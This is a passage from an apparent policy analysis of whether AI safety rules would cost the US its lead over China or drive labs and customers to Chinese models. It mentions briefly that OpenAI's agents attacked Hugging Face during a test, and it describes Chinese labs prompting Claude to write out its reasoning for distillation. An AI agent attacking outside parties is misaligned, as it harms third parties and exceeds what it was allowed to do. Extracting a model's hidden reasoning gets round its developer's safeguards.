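The Chinese filing would require less evaluation of a model for weapons risks, so a lab that objected to how long this work takes could find China easier. A lab that objected to the government having any say over a release would find China much worse. Any relocated lab's researchers would also have to teach the model to describe Chinese politics in a way the authorities accept, and some of them would resign rather than do it. If the lab kept its Californian customers, it would have to do this work in addition to meeting SB 53.

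### Sheehan's argument about regulation and competition

These rules also bear on the competitive claim. Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment researcher, writes that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for the past four years, and that its companies largely caught up with American ones in that time. When the generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further, but by early 2025 DeepSeek was alarming American investors.

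"China's regulation of AI didn't cause it to catch up with the United States," he writes, and he advises Washington not to copy Beijing's approach. In his view capital, researchers and computing power matter much more than regulation, and the same factors have since helped American labs regain some of their lead. He also credits the way China regulates, which is to issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often, and leave much of the detail to standards that companies help write.

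This refutes the simplest version of the competitive claim, that a country with binding AI rules must fall behind, but it doesn't show that such rules do no harm to its AI industry. Sheehan himself says that China's rules delayed some products and drove some companies out of the field, and nobody knows how much faster China would have caught up without them. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and distill its models.

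The comparison is also limited because the Chinese rules apply to the release of a service, so a company waiting for the CAC's decision could keep training its next model. China is therefore a fair precedent for a rule like SB 53, or for 30 days of testing before release. It is a much weaker precedent for licensing training runs, and almost no precedent for a ban on superintelligence.

### A lab that does only research in China

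The difference between release and research also gives supporters of the relocation claim their strongest reply. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 expressly excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A lab could put its researchers in Shanghai and sell its models only in America and Europe, without building a question bank or seeking approval from the CAC.

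The exemption means that censorship rules alone would not keep a determined lab out of China, but it is fairly narrow. If the lab supplied its model to a Chinese company for a public product, it could come under the rules again, because the deep synthesis rules also require some suppliers of the technology to file with regulators. A lab that relied on the exemption would therefore give up the Chinese market, one of the two main attractions of moving there. Chinese data and cybersecurity laws would still apply to its offices. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations in China to assist the state's intelligence work, so foreign customers would have concerns about sending the lab their documents.

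A research-only lab would also escape very little American law beyond a limit on training inside the United States, and it could escape that limit just as well by moving to Britain or Singapore.

A relocated lab would still be exposed to the Chinese state even if it had no customers in China. The best recent evidence of this exposure comes from a company that tried to leave the country.

### The Manus case

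Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports for a user. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post report republished by ChinaTechNews.

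In late December 2025 Meta bought Manus, formally a Singaporean company, for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would continue, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025).

On 8 January 2026 a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that officials would examine whether the Manus deal complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In early March the National Development and Reform Commission summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. After the meeting, officials told them that they could not leave the country. They could travel within China and faced no formal charges, according to the Financial Times report summarized in FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*.

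Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that on 27 April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale after a foreign investment review. Undoing it was awkward because Meta had already built the technology into its own systems and had paid the American venture capital firm Benchmark and other investors. Beijing gave the companies several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, or face penalties. Before the order, the two sides had discussed compromises that included the founders' departure. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which adds that Tencent and other Asian investors planned to cooperate.

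Meta complied, and from the beginning of June it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the sale. Two days later, eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026) described the separation as still under way.

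Manus is an agent company that built its product largely on other companies' models, and its purchase price was small by industry standards. If Beijing would go this far to keep it out of American ownership, it would probably go further for a lab that trained frontier models in Shanghai.

The case differs from a relocation because Manus's founders were Chinese and had developed the product in China, which gave officials a reason to regard the technology as Chinese. An American lab could say that its models came from San Francisco. That argument would hold for the models it brought, but it would weaken with each new model it trained in Shanghai. China has its own list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and some AI techniques are already on it.

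An American passport would not be complete protection either. In 2025 China stopped an American banker who worked for Wells Fargo from leaving. The Manus founders had moved their company out of China before the trouble began, and the Chinese government's hold on it came from what they left behind, including the legal entities in Beijing and Wuhan. A lab that moved to Shanghai would have its offices, computers and senior staff in China.

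The Manus measures applied to one deal and two named people, and were not a general ban on foreign money or foreign travel. After the order, China said it remained open to foreign technology investment, the South China Morning Post reported. But investors with stakes in Chinese AI companies warned that such orders could scare off foreign backers, according to The Decoder. The Wall Street Journal had reported in early 2025 that the authorities were advising leading Chinese AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, whereas the exit bans a year later were compulsory.

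A lab that moved to China would need Beijing's permission to bring its technology home, a risk for its directors that American safety law does not pose. California can fine a company for failing to publish a report, but the company can still sell itself to any buyer the federal government allows, and its founders can leave whenever they like.

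## How much lead a safety rule would cost

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). If Sacks is right, anyone who opposes a safety rule because it would shrink that lead should be able to say by how many months.

On current evidence, a law like California's SB 53 would shorten American labs' lead by a few days. Holding every new model back for 30 days of testing would shorten the lead in public models by at most 30 days, and probably less. Taking away half of the labs' computing power would shorten their lead by around three months, or nearly half. These figures come from simple models with uncertain inputs, but even if the SB 53 estimate were ten times too low, the labs would keep most of their lead under that law.

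### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into an index of AI capabilities. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

DeepSeek's models show how much the US lead can vary. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Many people concluded that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek's claim that it had spent only about $6 million on training added to the alarm, although that figure left out the experiments before the final training run.

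DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, less than two points below o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released 11 days after R1. In February 2025, R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, according to a Stanford report that Futurism describes.

DeepSeek later fell further behind. Its V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, more than nine points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out 13 days earlier. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed V3.2's score on 16 April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, so the lag could be anywhere from about five months to ten or more.

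DeepSeek then released V4 in the spring of 2026. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and DeepSeek presented it as roughly equal to two current American models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro was particularly weak in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, and nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's results show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, whereas an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady.

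The British government's AI Security Institute put the same model closer to the frontier. It found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had estimated the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The disagreement continues over newer models. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable. But Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that the American and British governments had jointly judged it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

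### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese labs are, perhaps unintentionally, training their models to do well on the published tests. His analysis, reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, would help explain why DeepSeek rated V4 more highly than CAISI did.

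The choice of dates can matter even more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until the following April. Measured from the announcement rather than the release, DeepSeek's V3.2 was more than eleven months behind o3 instead of seven and a half. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have improved o3 in the meantime, but it shows that a lab can have a working model months before the public can use it.

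Epoch generally measures the American lead from public release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that this understates the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The writer's personal estimate is that this adds two months, which would put Chinese labs seven months behind the best public American models and about nine months behind the best internal ones.

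Labs also release models at irregular intervals. If an American lab releases one model in January and a much better one in June, a Chinese model with capabilities between the two has no exact American match, so the analyst has to estimate when American labs passed that level.

Finally, nearly all these figures are historical. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the present frontier. The second is a forecast, and it depends on chips, staff and rules that may change in the meantime. A lawmaker considering a new rule needs the forecast but usually has only the historical figure.

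### What sustains the lead and what shrinks it

The main American advantage is computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Export controls account for much of the difference.

IFP used the past relationship between computing and model capabilities to convert that ratio into time, which implied that Chinese labs should be about 13 months behind. They are only about half that far behind, so IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate how much distillation had helped them, and arrived at about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce, and says that other estimates are in the same range but vary a good deal.

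Distillation works because a strong model's answers demonstrate skills that its developer spent heavily to produce. American labs now spend more than half of their computing on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A Chinese lab that collects the successful solutions can skip much of the search. CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, points out that the lab can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the model (CNAS 2026).

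Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. But DeepSeek owned both models, while a lab that distills Claude has to use paid accounts that Anthropic is trying to close. Such a lab also wants to improve a very large model, not a small one. IFP's figure for distillation is therefore less certain than its figure for computing.

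Chinese labs have tried to distill US models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes a technique that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, in which prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic sells these models and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in making distillation look important.

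Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The estimate agrees with IFP's figures but is weak confirmation, since Khan has co-written a report for IFP.

The ratio of 16 to 1 is open to question, because other estimates are lower. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also discusses a fivefold advantage. But these are national totals and include chips not used for frontier models, so IFP's comparison of the leading labs is more useful here.

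With IFP's conversion from computing power to time, a ratio of 5.3 to 1 gives a lead of only about 7.8 months. Chinese labs would then be almost exactly where you would expect from their computing power, and distillation would explain little more than a month of their progress.

Chinese labs also benefit from better methods, some of which they invented. Kyle Chan told a House committee that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, largely out of necessity. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 88 times as much computing to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet R1 scored slightly higher. Part of the reason is that the version of Grok 3 Epoch scored did not reason at length before answering, but the example shows how much one good method can help a lab with few chips.

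ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains the small gap, because American labs can run more experiments and also adopt what Chinese labs publish. Epoch AI thinks learning from competitors is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortfall in computing power either. A lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release still has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the rival keeps improving.

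### What compliance would cost

IFP's figures make it possible to estimate what a lab loses when a rule takes up part of its computing. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If American labs lose a share *c* of their computing, they lose this many months of lead:

3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*))

The logarithm is the number of doublings the labs have lost. If they lose half their computing, 1 / (1 − 0.5) is 2, so they lose one doubling, or 3.25 months of lead.

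Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, instead counts a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years, which makes each doubling worth 3.6 to 7.2 months.

| Computing lost | Lead lost, using IFP's figures | Lead lost, using Alexander's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 17 to 33 days |
| 20% | 32 days | 35 to 71 days |
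| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 7.2 to 14.4 months |

Alexander estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1 percent. Together, the two increases would reduce a 10-to-1 advantage to roughly 9.8 to 1.

The basis for this is thin. He guessed the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and supposed a large lab might have to spend $25 million on similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which made testing about a thousandth of the training cost. People he asked at AI labs suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. The second 1 percent is his guess for audits and chip-tracking rules whose details he did not know.

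The estimate comes from a few assumed budgets and some informal conversations, and nobody has checked it against a lab's accounts. It is still useful even if it is inaccurate, because if the true cost were 20 percent of a lab's resources instead of 2, American labs would lose about a month by IFP's figures. No one has shown that writing a safety framework and reporting incidents takes close to that much.

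A more serious weakness is that the formula counts only computing, while the lab employees told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. A lab with plenty of chips can still lose two weeks because its engineers are waiting for an auditor, and those two weeks have to be added directly to the total.

### What holding a release would cost

If the government requires a lab to test a finished model for *d* months before releasing it, the lab can still use the model internally and train its successor during that time. The lab's customers get the model later, but so do the Chinese labs that want to distill it.

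How much the hold reduces the American lead depends on how much it also delays Chinese labs. Let *d* be the length of the hold and *s* the Chinese delay as a fraction of *d*. If a 30-day hold makes the matching Chinese model arrive 15 days later than it otherwise would have, *s* is 0.5. The gap between the two public releases narrows by (1 − *s*)*d*, while the gap between the American lab finishing its model and the Chinese lab matching it widens by *sd*.

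For a 30-day hold, the length of the voluntary testing period in Trump's June 2026 order, this gives:

| Value of *s* | Delay to Chinese labs | Public gap | Gap to the lab's internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 days narrower | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 15 days | 15 days narrower | 15 days wider |
| 1 | 30 days | Unchanged | 30 days wider |

A 30-day hold would cut a public gap of seven months, or 213 days, to 183 days in the worst case. Holding every later model for 30 days would not shrink the gap further, because each model would still come out only 30 days later than it would have without the rule. It would do so only if the holds also slowed work on the next model, for example by delaying the revenue that pays for it.

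No one has measured *s*, but IFP's estimate suggests a rough value. Suppose distillation always closes half the distance between what a Chinese lab could build alone and the best American model it can query. If the hold makes that American model a month less advanced, the Chinese lab's model ends up half a month less advanced, so *s* is 0.5. With the national computing ratio of about 5 to 1, distillation closes only about a sixth of the distance, so *s* would be about 0.17 and a 30-day hold would shorten the public lead by 25 days.

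Other evidence is mixed. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic introduces something new, which suggests that Chinese labs often wait to see what works. A hold would make them wait longer. But ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. The more labs follow ByteDance, the lower *s* will be. Espionage also lowers *s*, because a spy can steal a model or a research idea before anyone releases it.

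Which gap matters depends on what people fear about Chinese competition. The public gap matters when companies choose between American and Chinese models, because they can buy only what is on sale. For cyberattacks, the internal gap also matters, because defenders can use an unreleased model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. The government's 30-day program gives defenders some time to do that.

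### ChinaTalk's case for a slower frontier

ChinaTalk considers a slowdown longer than 30 days and concludes that deliberately slowing American AI is more compatible with keeping the lead over China than many people think. The argument relies on "drafting", a cycling term for riding in another rider's slipstream. Here it includes distillation, buying last year's training data at a discount, copying methods that American labs have proved, and hearing about new ones from researchers. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

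One of ChinaTalk's two scenarios is a longer delay before release. If learning from released American models puts Chinese labs about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American labs hold their models for an extra six months, the balance may hardly change, because Chinese labs would also go roughly six months without new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese labs, and possibly widen it.

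That example assumes *s* is close to 1. With an *s* of 0.5, a six-month hold would cut the public gap from seven months to four, while the internal gap would grow from nine months to 12. With an *s* of 0, the public gap would shrink to one month, and American customers might reasonably ask why they should wait. A 30-day hold is fairly safe whatever the value of *s*, but the case for a six-month hold depends on *s* being close to 1, which nobody has tested.

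In the other scenario, the government limits what labs can use, such as total computing power or AI that automates AI research. According to ChinaTalk, this would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A lab that gives up half its chips would lose much less than half its capability.

The compliance formula partly supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that a safety rule would probably not erase the whole lead. Losing half their computing would set American labs back 3.25 months, out of a lead of roughly seven. If distillation closes half of whatever gap exists, the visible gap would shrink by only about 1.6 months, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to copy and would slow down too. But at the upper end of Alexander's conversion, American labs would lose 7.2 months, which is the whole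 public lead. They would most likely keep some of their lead, but this is far from guaranteed.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like, and that how much China benefits from American advances depends on when one measures it.

### The training pauses of 2026

The closest thing to a real test came in the summer of 2026, when two labs paused some of their own work. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press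 reported.

The US lead did not visibly collapse. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting its hold, and in autumn Epoch estimated that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind US models, which is close to the long-run average. This is some evidence against the idea that any interruption would let China win the race.

This evidence is weak, though, partly because the August pause lasted only two weeks, far less than the margin of error in any estimate of the gap. Each lab also stopped only some of its training while its American competitors kept working, so the US frontier could still advance during a pause. Chinese labs had other problems that autumn. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips, and American labs were making distillation harder.

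The most basic problem is that it is too early to measure how long Chinese labs will take to match the American models delayed in August and September. If they take about seven months, they will not match them until the spring of 2027, and even then it will be hard to separate the effect of the pauses from that of everything else that happened.

### When small costs add up

Opponents of safety rules could accept all of this and still argue that one undemanding law leads to another. For rules that use up computing, the formula is fairly reassuring. Ten separate rules that each took 2 percent of a lab's computing would set the lab back 29 days in total. Nor would the delay grow over time. A lab that is permanently 2 percent short stays about three days behind where it would have been, as long as computing on both sides keeps growing at the same rate.

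A rule that slows the work itself would cause a delay that grows every year. If waiting for approvals and filling in reports slowed American research by 2 percent, the labs would lose just over seven days a year, or about 37 days over five years. At 10 percent, they would lose about six months over five years. That would erase nearly the entire public lead unless Chinese labs slowed down as well.

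This is the stronger version of the argument that rules accumulate, and it fits what the lab employees told Alexander about delay. If it is right, lawmakers should worry less about the price of a test and more about whether engineers have to stop while they wait for the result. SB 53 does not require anyone to stop, because a lab can publish its report and release its model on the same day. Illinois' annual audits could cause more delay, but they do not have to if auditors work alongside the engineers.

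### If AI speeds up AI research

A month's delay may also matter more in the future than it does now. If a lab's newest model helps it build the next one faster, getting that model a month late means the lab loses that month's extra progress and also starts the following model later.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds mixed evidence that automating AI research is speeding up AI progress. Labs are clearly automating more of their research, and Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend. But Epoch's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

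If a new model made research 1.5 times as fast, keeping it from a lab's researchers for 30 days would set the lab back by 15 days of progress at the old speed. If the model made research three times as fast, the same delay would set the lab back by 60 days. Halting all research for those 30 days would raise that loss to 90 days, because the lab would also lose the progress it could have made without the model.

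A hold on public release avoids most of this compounding, because the lab can use the model in its own research while the testers examine it. Limits on automated research do not avoid it, because they restrict the faster work itself. The danger of compounding is therefore a good reason to be careful with such limits, but not a reason to oppose transparency laws or a short testing period before release.

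Fist and colleagues favor limits that would apply only if automated research crossed a defined danger threshold. Labs would then move chips and staff to safety research or new applications. They think even this slower automated research could bring much faster progress than today's. They may be right, but if China adopted no such limit, its labs would have a chance to catch up when a month's lead mattered most. ChinaTalk's compute scenario is least reliable here, because its reasoning about diminishing returns comes from a period when people did most of the research.

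### If the labs block distillation

The argument for release delays depends on Chinese labs continuing to learn from American models. To prevent that, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data collected this way by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

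If these measures work, *s* falls toward zero for future models, and a 30-day hold shortens the public lead by nearly the full 30 days. But the lead itself would be larger. If China were 13 months behind without distillation, the hold would reduce the gap to 12 months, still far more than today's seven.

The measures may not work for long, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because a developer has to see the files the model edits and the tests it runs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents published in The Straits Times, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, though it cannot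 reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter rules on chip rental and distillation could together widen the American lead to nine months. Those two extra months would be far more than the time lost to a law like SB 53. Someone who wants to protect the lead would gain more from tightening those rules than from blocking a disclosure law, and could support both the tighter rules and the disclosure law.

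### Rules on the businesses that use AI

None of these calculations covers rules on companies that use AI instead of developing it. Complying with Colorado's AI Act, for example, uses almost none of a frontier lab's computing power.

Alexander thinks regulation could really help China if it discouraged American businesses from using AI. He says China expects to trail in chips and models for about ten years and hopes to make up for it by using its models sooner in factories, robots and weapons. A somewhat better American model would be of limited value if businesses were afraid to use it.

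An adoption delay can easily be longer than the capability gap. If an American hospital takes a year to approve each new model while a Chinese hospital adopts the best Chinese one at once, the American hospital will be using technology about five months older than the Chinese hospital's, even though the United States is seven months ahead. No one has measured how much delay Colorado's law would cause, and many hospitals would be slow even without it. But a rule of this kind could set the United States back more than SB 53 without changing the gap between the best models.

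## Whether customers would turn to Chinese models

A lab can keep its technical lead and still lose users, because many buyers do not need the best model. From 7 to 13 September 2026, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the Chinese models led despite being less capable.

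Chinese models have gained many users since 2025, and the evidence suggests this is mainly because they are cheaper. No one has traced any measured part of the shift to safety regulation. Usage figures would support the claim that regulation drives customers to Chinese models only if they showed that customers left because a safety rule had delayed, restricted or raised the price of an American model.

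### Where the 61 percent comes from

In a Lawfare essay, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all OpenRouter traffic and the second is a share of usage among the top models only.

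In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, studied 100 trillion tokens. They found that Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 percent of all tokens in one week of late 2024. Their share reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025 and averaged 13 percent over the year to November.

The 61 percent figure in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) covers only the ten most-used models in one week of February 2026. Gülen reports that the Chinese models in the top ten processed 5.3 trillion of the group's 8.7 trillion tokens. The whole platform processed about 12.1 trillion tokens, so those Chinese models accounted for 44 percent of the total. The full Chinese share was somewhat higher, because the count excludes Chinese models outside the top ten.

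That week was also unusual because two coding tools, Kilo Code and Cline, had been offering the leading Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, for free. Without that model, the Chinese share of the remaining top-ten tokens would have been 46 percent.

The essay is still right that usage is shifting toward Chinese models. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analyzed a year of OpenRouter's public data and found that Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March 2026 and had nearly two-thirds of usage in July. Free Chinese models do not explain the trend, since they accounted for only about 10 percent of traffic.

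Later reports also require careful reading. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes 86.7 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 19 trillion to American models, out of 172 trillion for the week of 5 to 11 October. The Chinese share is 50 percent of the total, or 82 percent without the 66 trillion tokens that the article assigns to neither country. Chinese usage supposedly rose by 51 percent in that week while the total rose by less than 4 percent, which suggests that the count did not cover the same models in both weeks.

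### Whom OpenRouter represents

OpenRouter has usage data only for its own customers, who are more likely than others to try a cheap new model. The service appeals most to developers who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through its usual cloud provider. Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, calls OpenRouter the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating, but Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, tries to sample the whole audience.

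TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, estimates that OpenRouter handles 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens. If the higher figure is right, a gain of 60 percentage points on OpenRouter amounts to 1.2 percent of global usage. The estimate is rough and dates from February. OpenRouter's weekly traffic has since grown about fourteenfold, though usage elsewhere has grown too.

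According to OpenRouter's own study, its data leave out models that companies run on their own hardware, along with much enterprise use. Omitting self-hosted models probably makes Chinese adoption look lower than it is, while omitting enterprise use probably makes it look higher. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States, so the overall figures are also weak evidence about American customers.

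Separate figures for American companies show a similar rise. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that these companies sent 4.5 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, but more than 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, puts the share at 63 percent in the first week of July and about 58 percent later that month.

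### Tokens, downloads and revenue

Token counts don't measure spending, because some tokens cost more than others. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much as cheap ones. If Chinese models processed 61 percent of the tokens and American models processed the rest at ten times the price, Chinese models would account for 14 percent of the spending, or 5 percent if the American models charged thirty times the price.

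According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. American labs could therefore lose most of the token traffic on a marketplace and still earn most of the industry's revenue.

Measuring use in tokens also favors models that people use for long automated jobs. A software agent that rereads the same files all night uses far more tokens than a lawyer asking for advice on a contract. Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told a publication, possibly Gülen's, that American firms use Chinese models heavily for agents.

 

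Downloads show how many developers build on Chinese models, but not how much people use what they build. A single download may end as an abandoned experiment or serve thousands of customers. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, which credits some of its figures to Stanford researchers, puts Chinese models at 17.1 percent of downloads and American models at 15.8 percent. It also says developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026.

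There is less evidence from businesses themselves. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that about 80 percent of startups using open-source AI run Chinese models. This is an investor's impression, not a survey result, and it leaves out startups that use closed models such as Claude.

### Why customers switch

Companies that explain why they switched to Chinese models usually cite cost. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Cost Pressures Mount* reports that Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the move had made operating costs "crash to the ground", and the company stands to save millions of dollars within months. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, also said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, according to Fortune (2026).

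Safety rules can explain very little of the price difference between US and Chinese models. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens and Zhipu's GLM-5 cost $2.55. If compliance made up 2 percent of Anthropic's price, in line with Scott Alexander's guess about training costs, abolishing the rules would save the customer 50 cents and leave a gap of almost $22.

Price did not always matter this much. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter in 2025 and found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. This is a comparison between different models, so it does not predict how usage changes when one model gets cheaper. They expected customers to become more sensitive to price as models became more similar in quality, and the events of 2026 fit that expectation.

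American labs have responded by competing on price. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Existing safety laws allowed both companies to do this.

Open weights also appeal to businesses because they make it possible to adapt the model, choose who runs it, and keep data under internal control, as Mint observes. Many users reach Chinese models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. An American lab could offer the same freedom by publishing its weights, which none of the state laws forbids.

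Some customers also fear losing access. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the Fable 5 order showed foreign governments and businesses that depending on American AI was risky. They cite a post by Palantir, an American defense contractor, that urged customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate." This fear is more closely tied to regulation, because a government that can suspend a model on safety grounds can cut off the people who rely on it.

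Chinese models' share among American companies had been rising since the middle of 2025. It tripled after mid-January 2026, two weeks after SB 53 took effect, and a defender of the competitive claim might cite that timing. But SB 53 did not require any lab to withhold a model, and neither Lindy nor Coinbase gave the law as a reason.

### The Fable 5 withdrawal as a test

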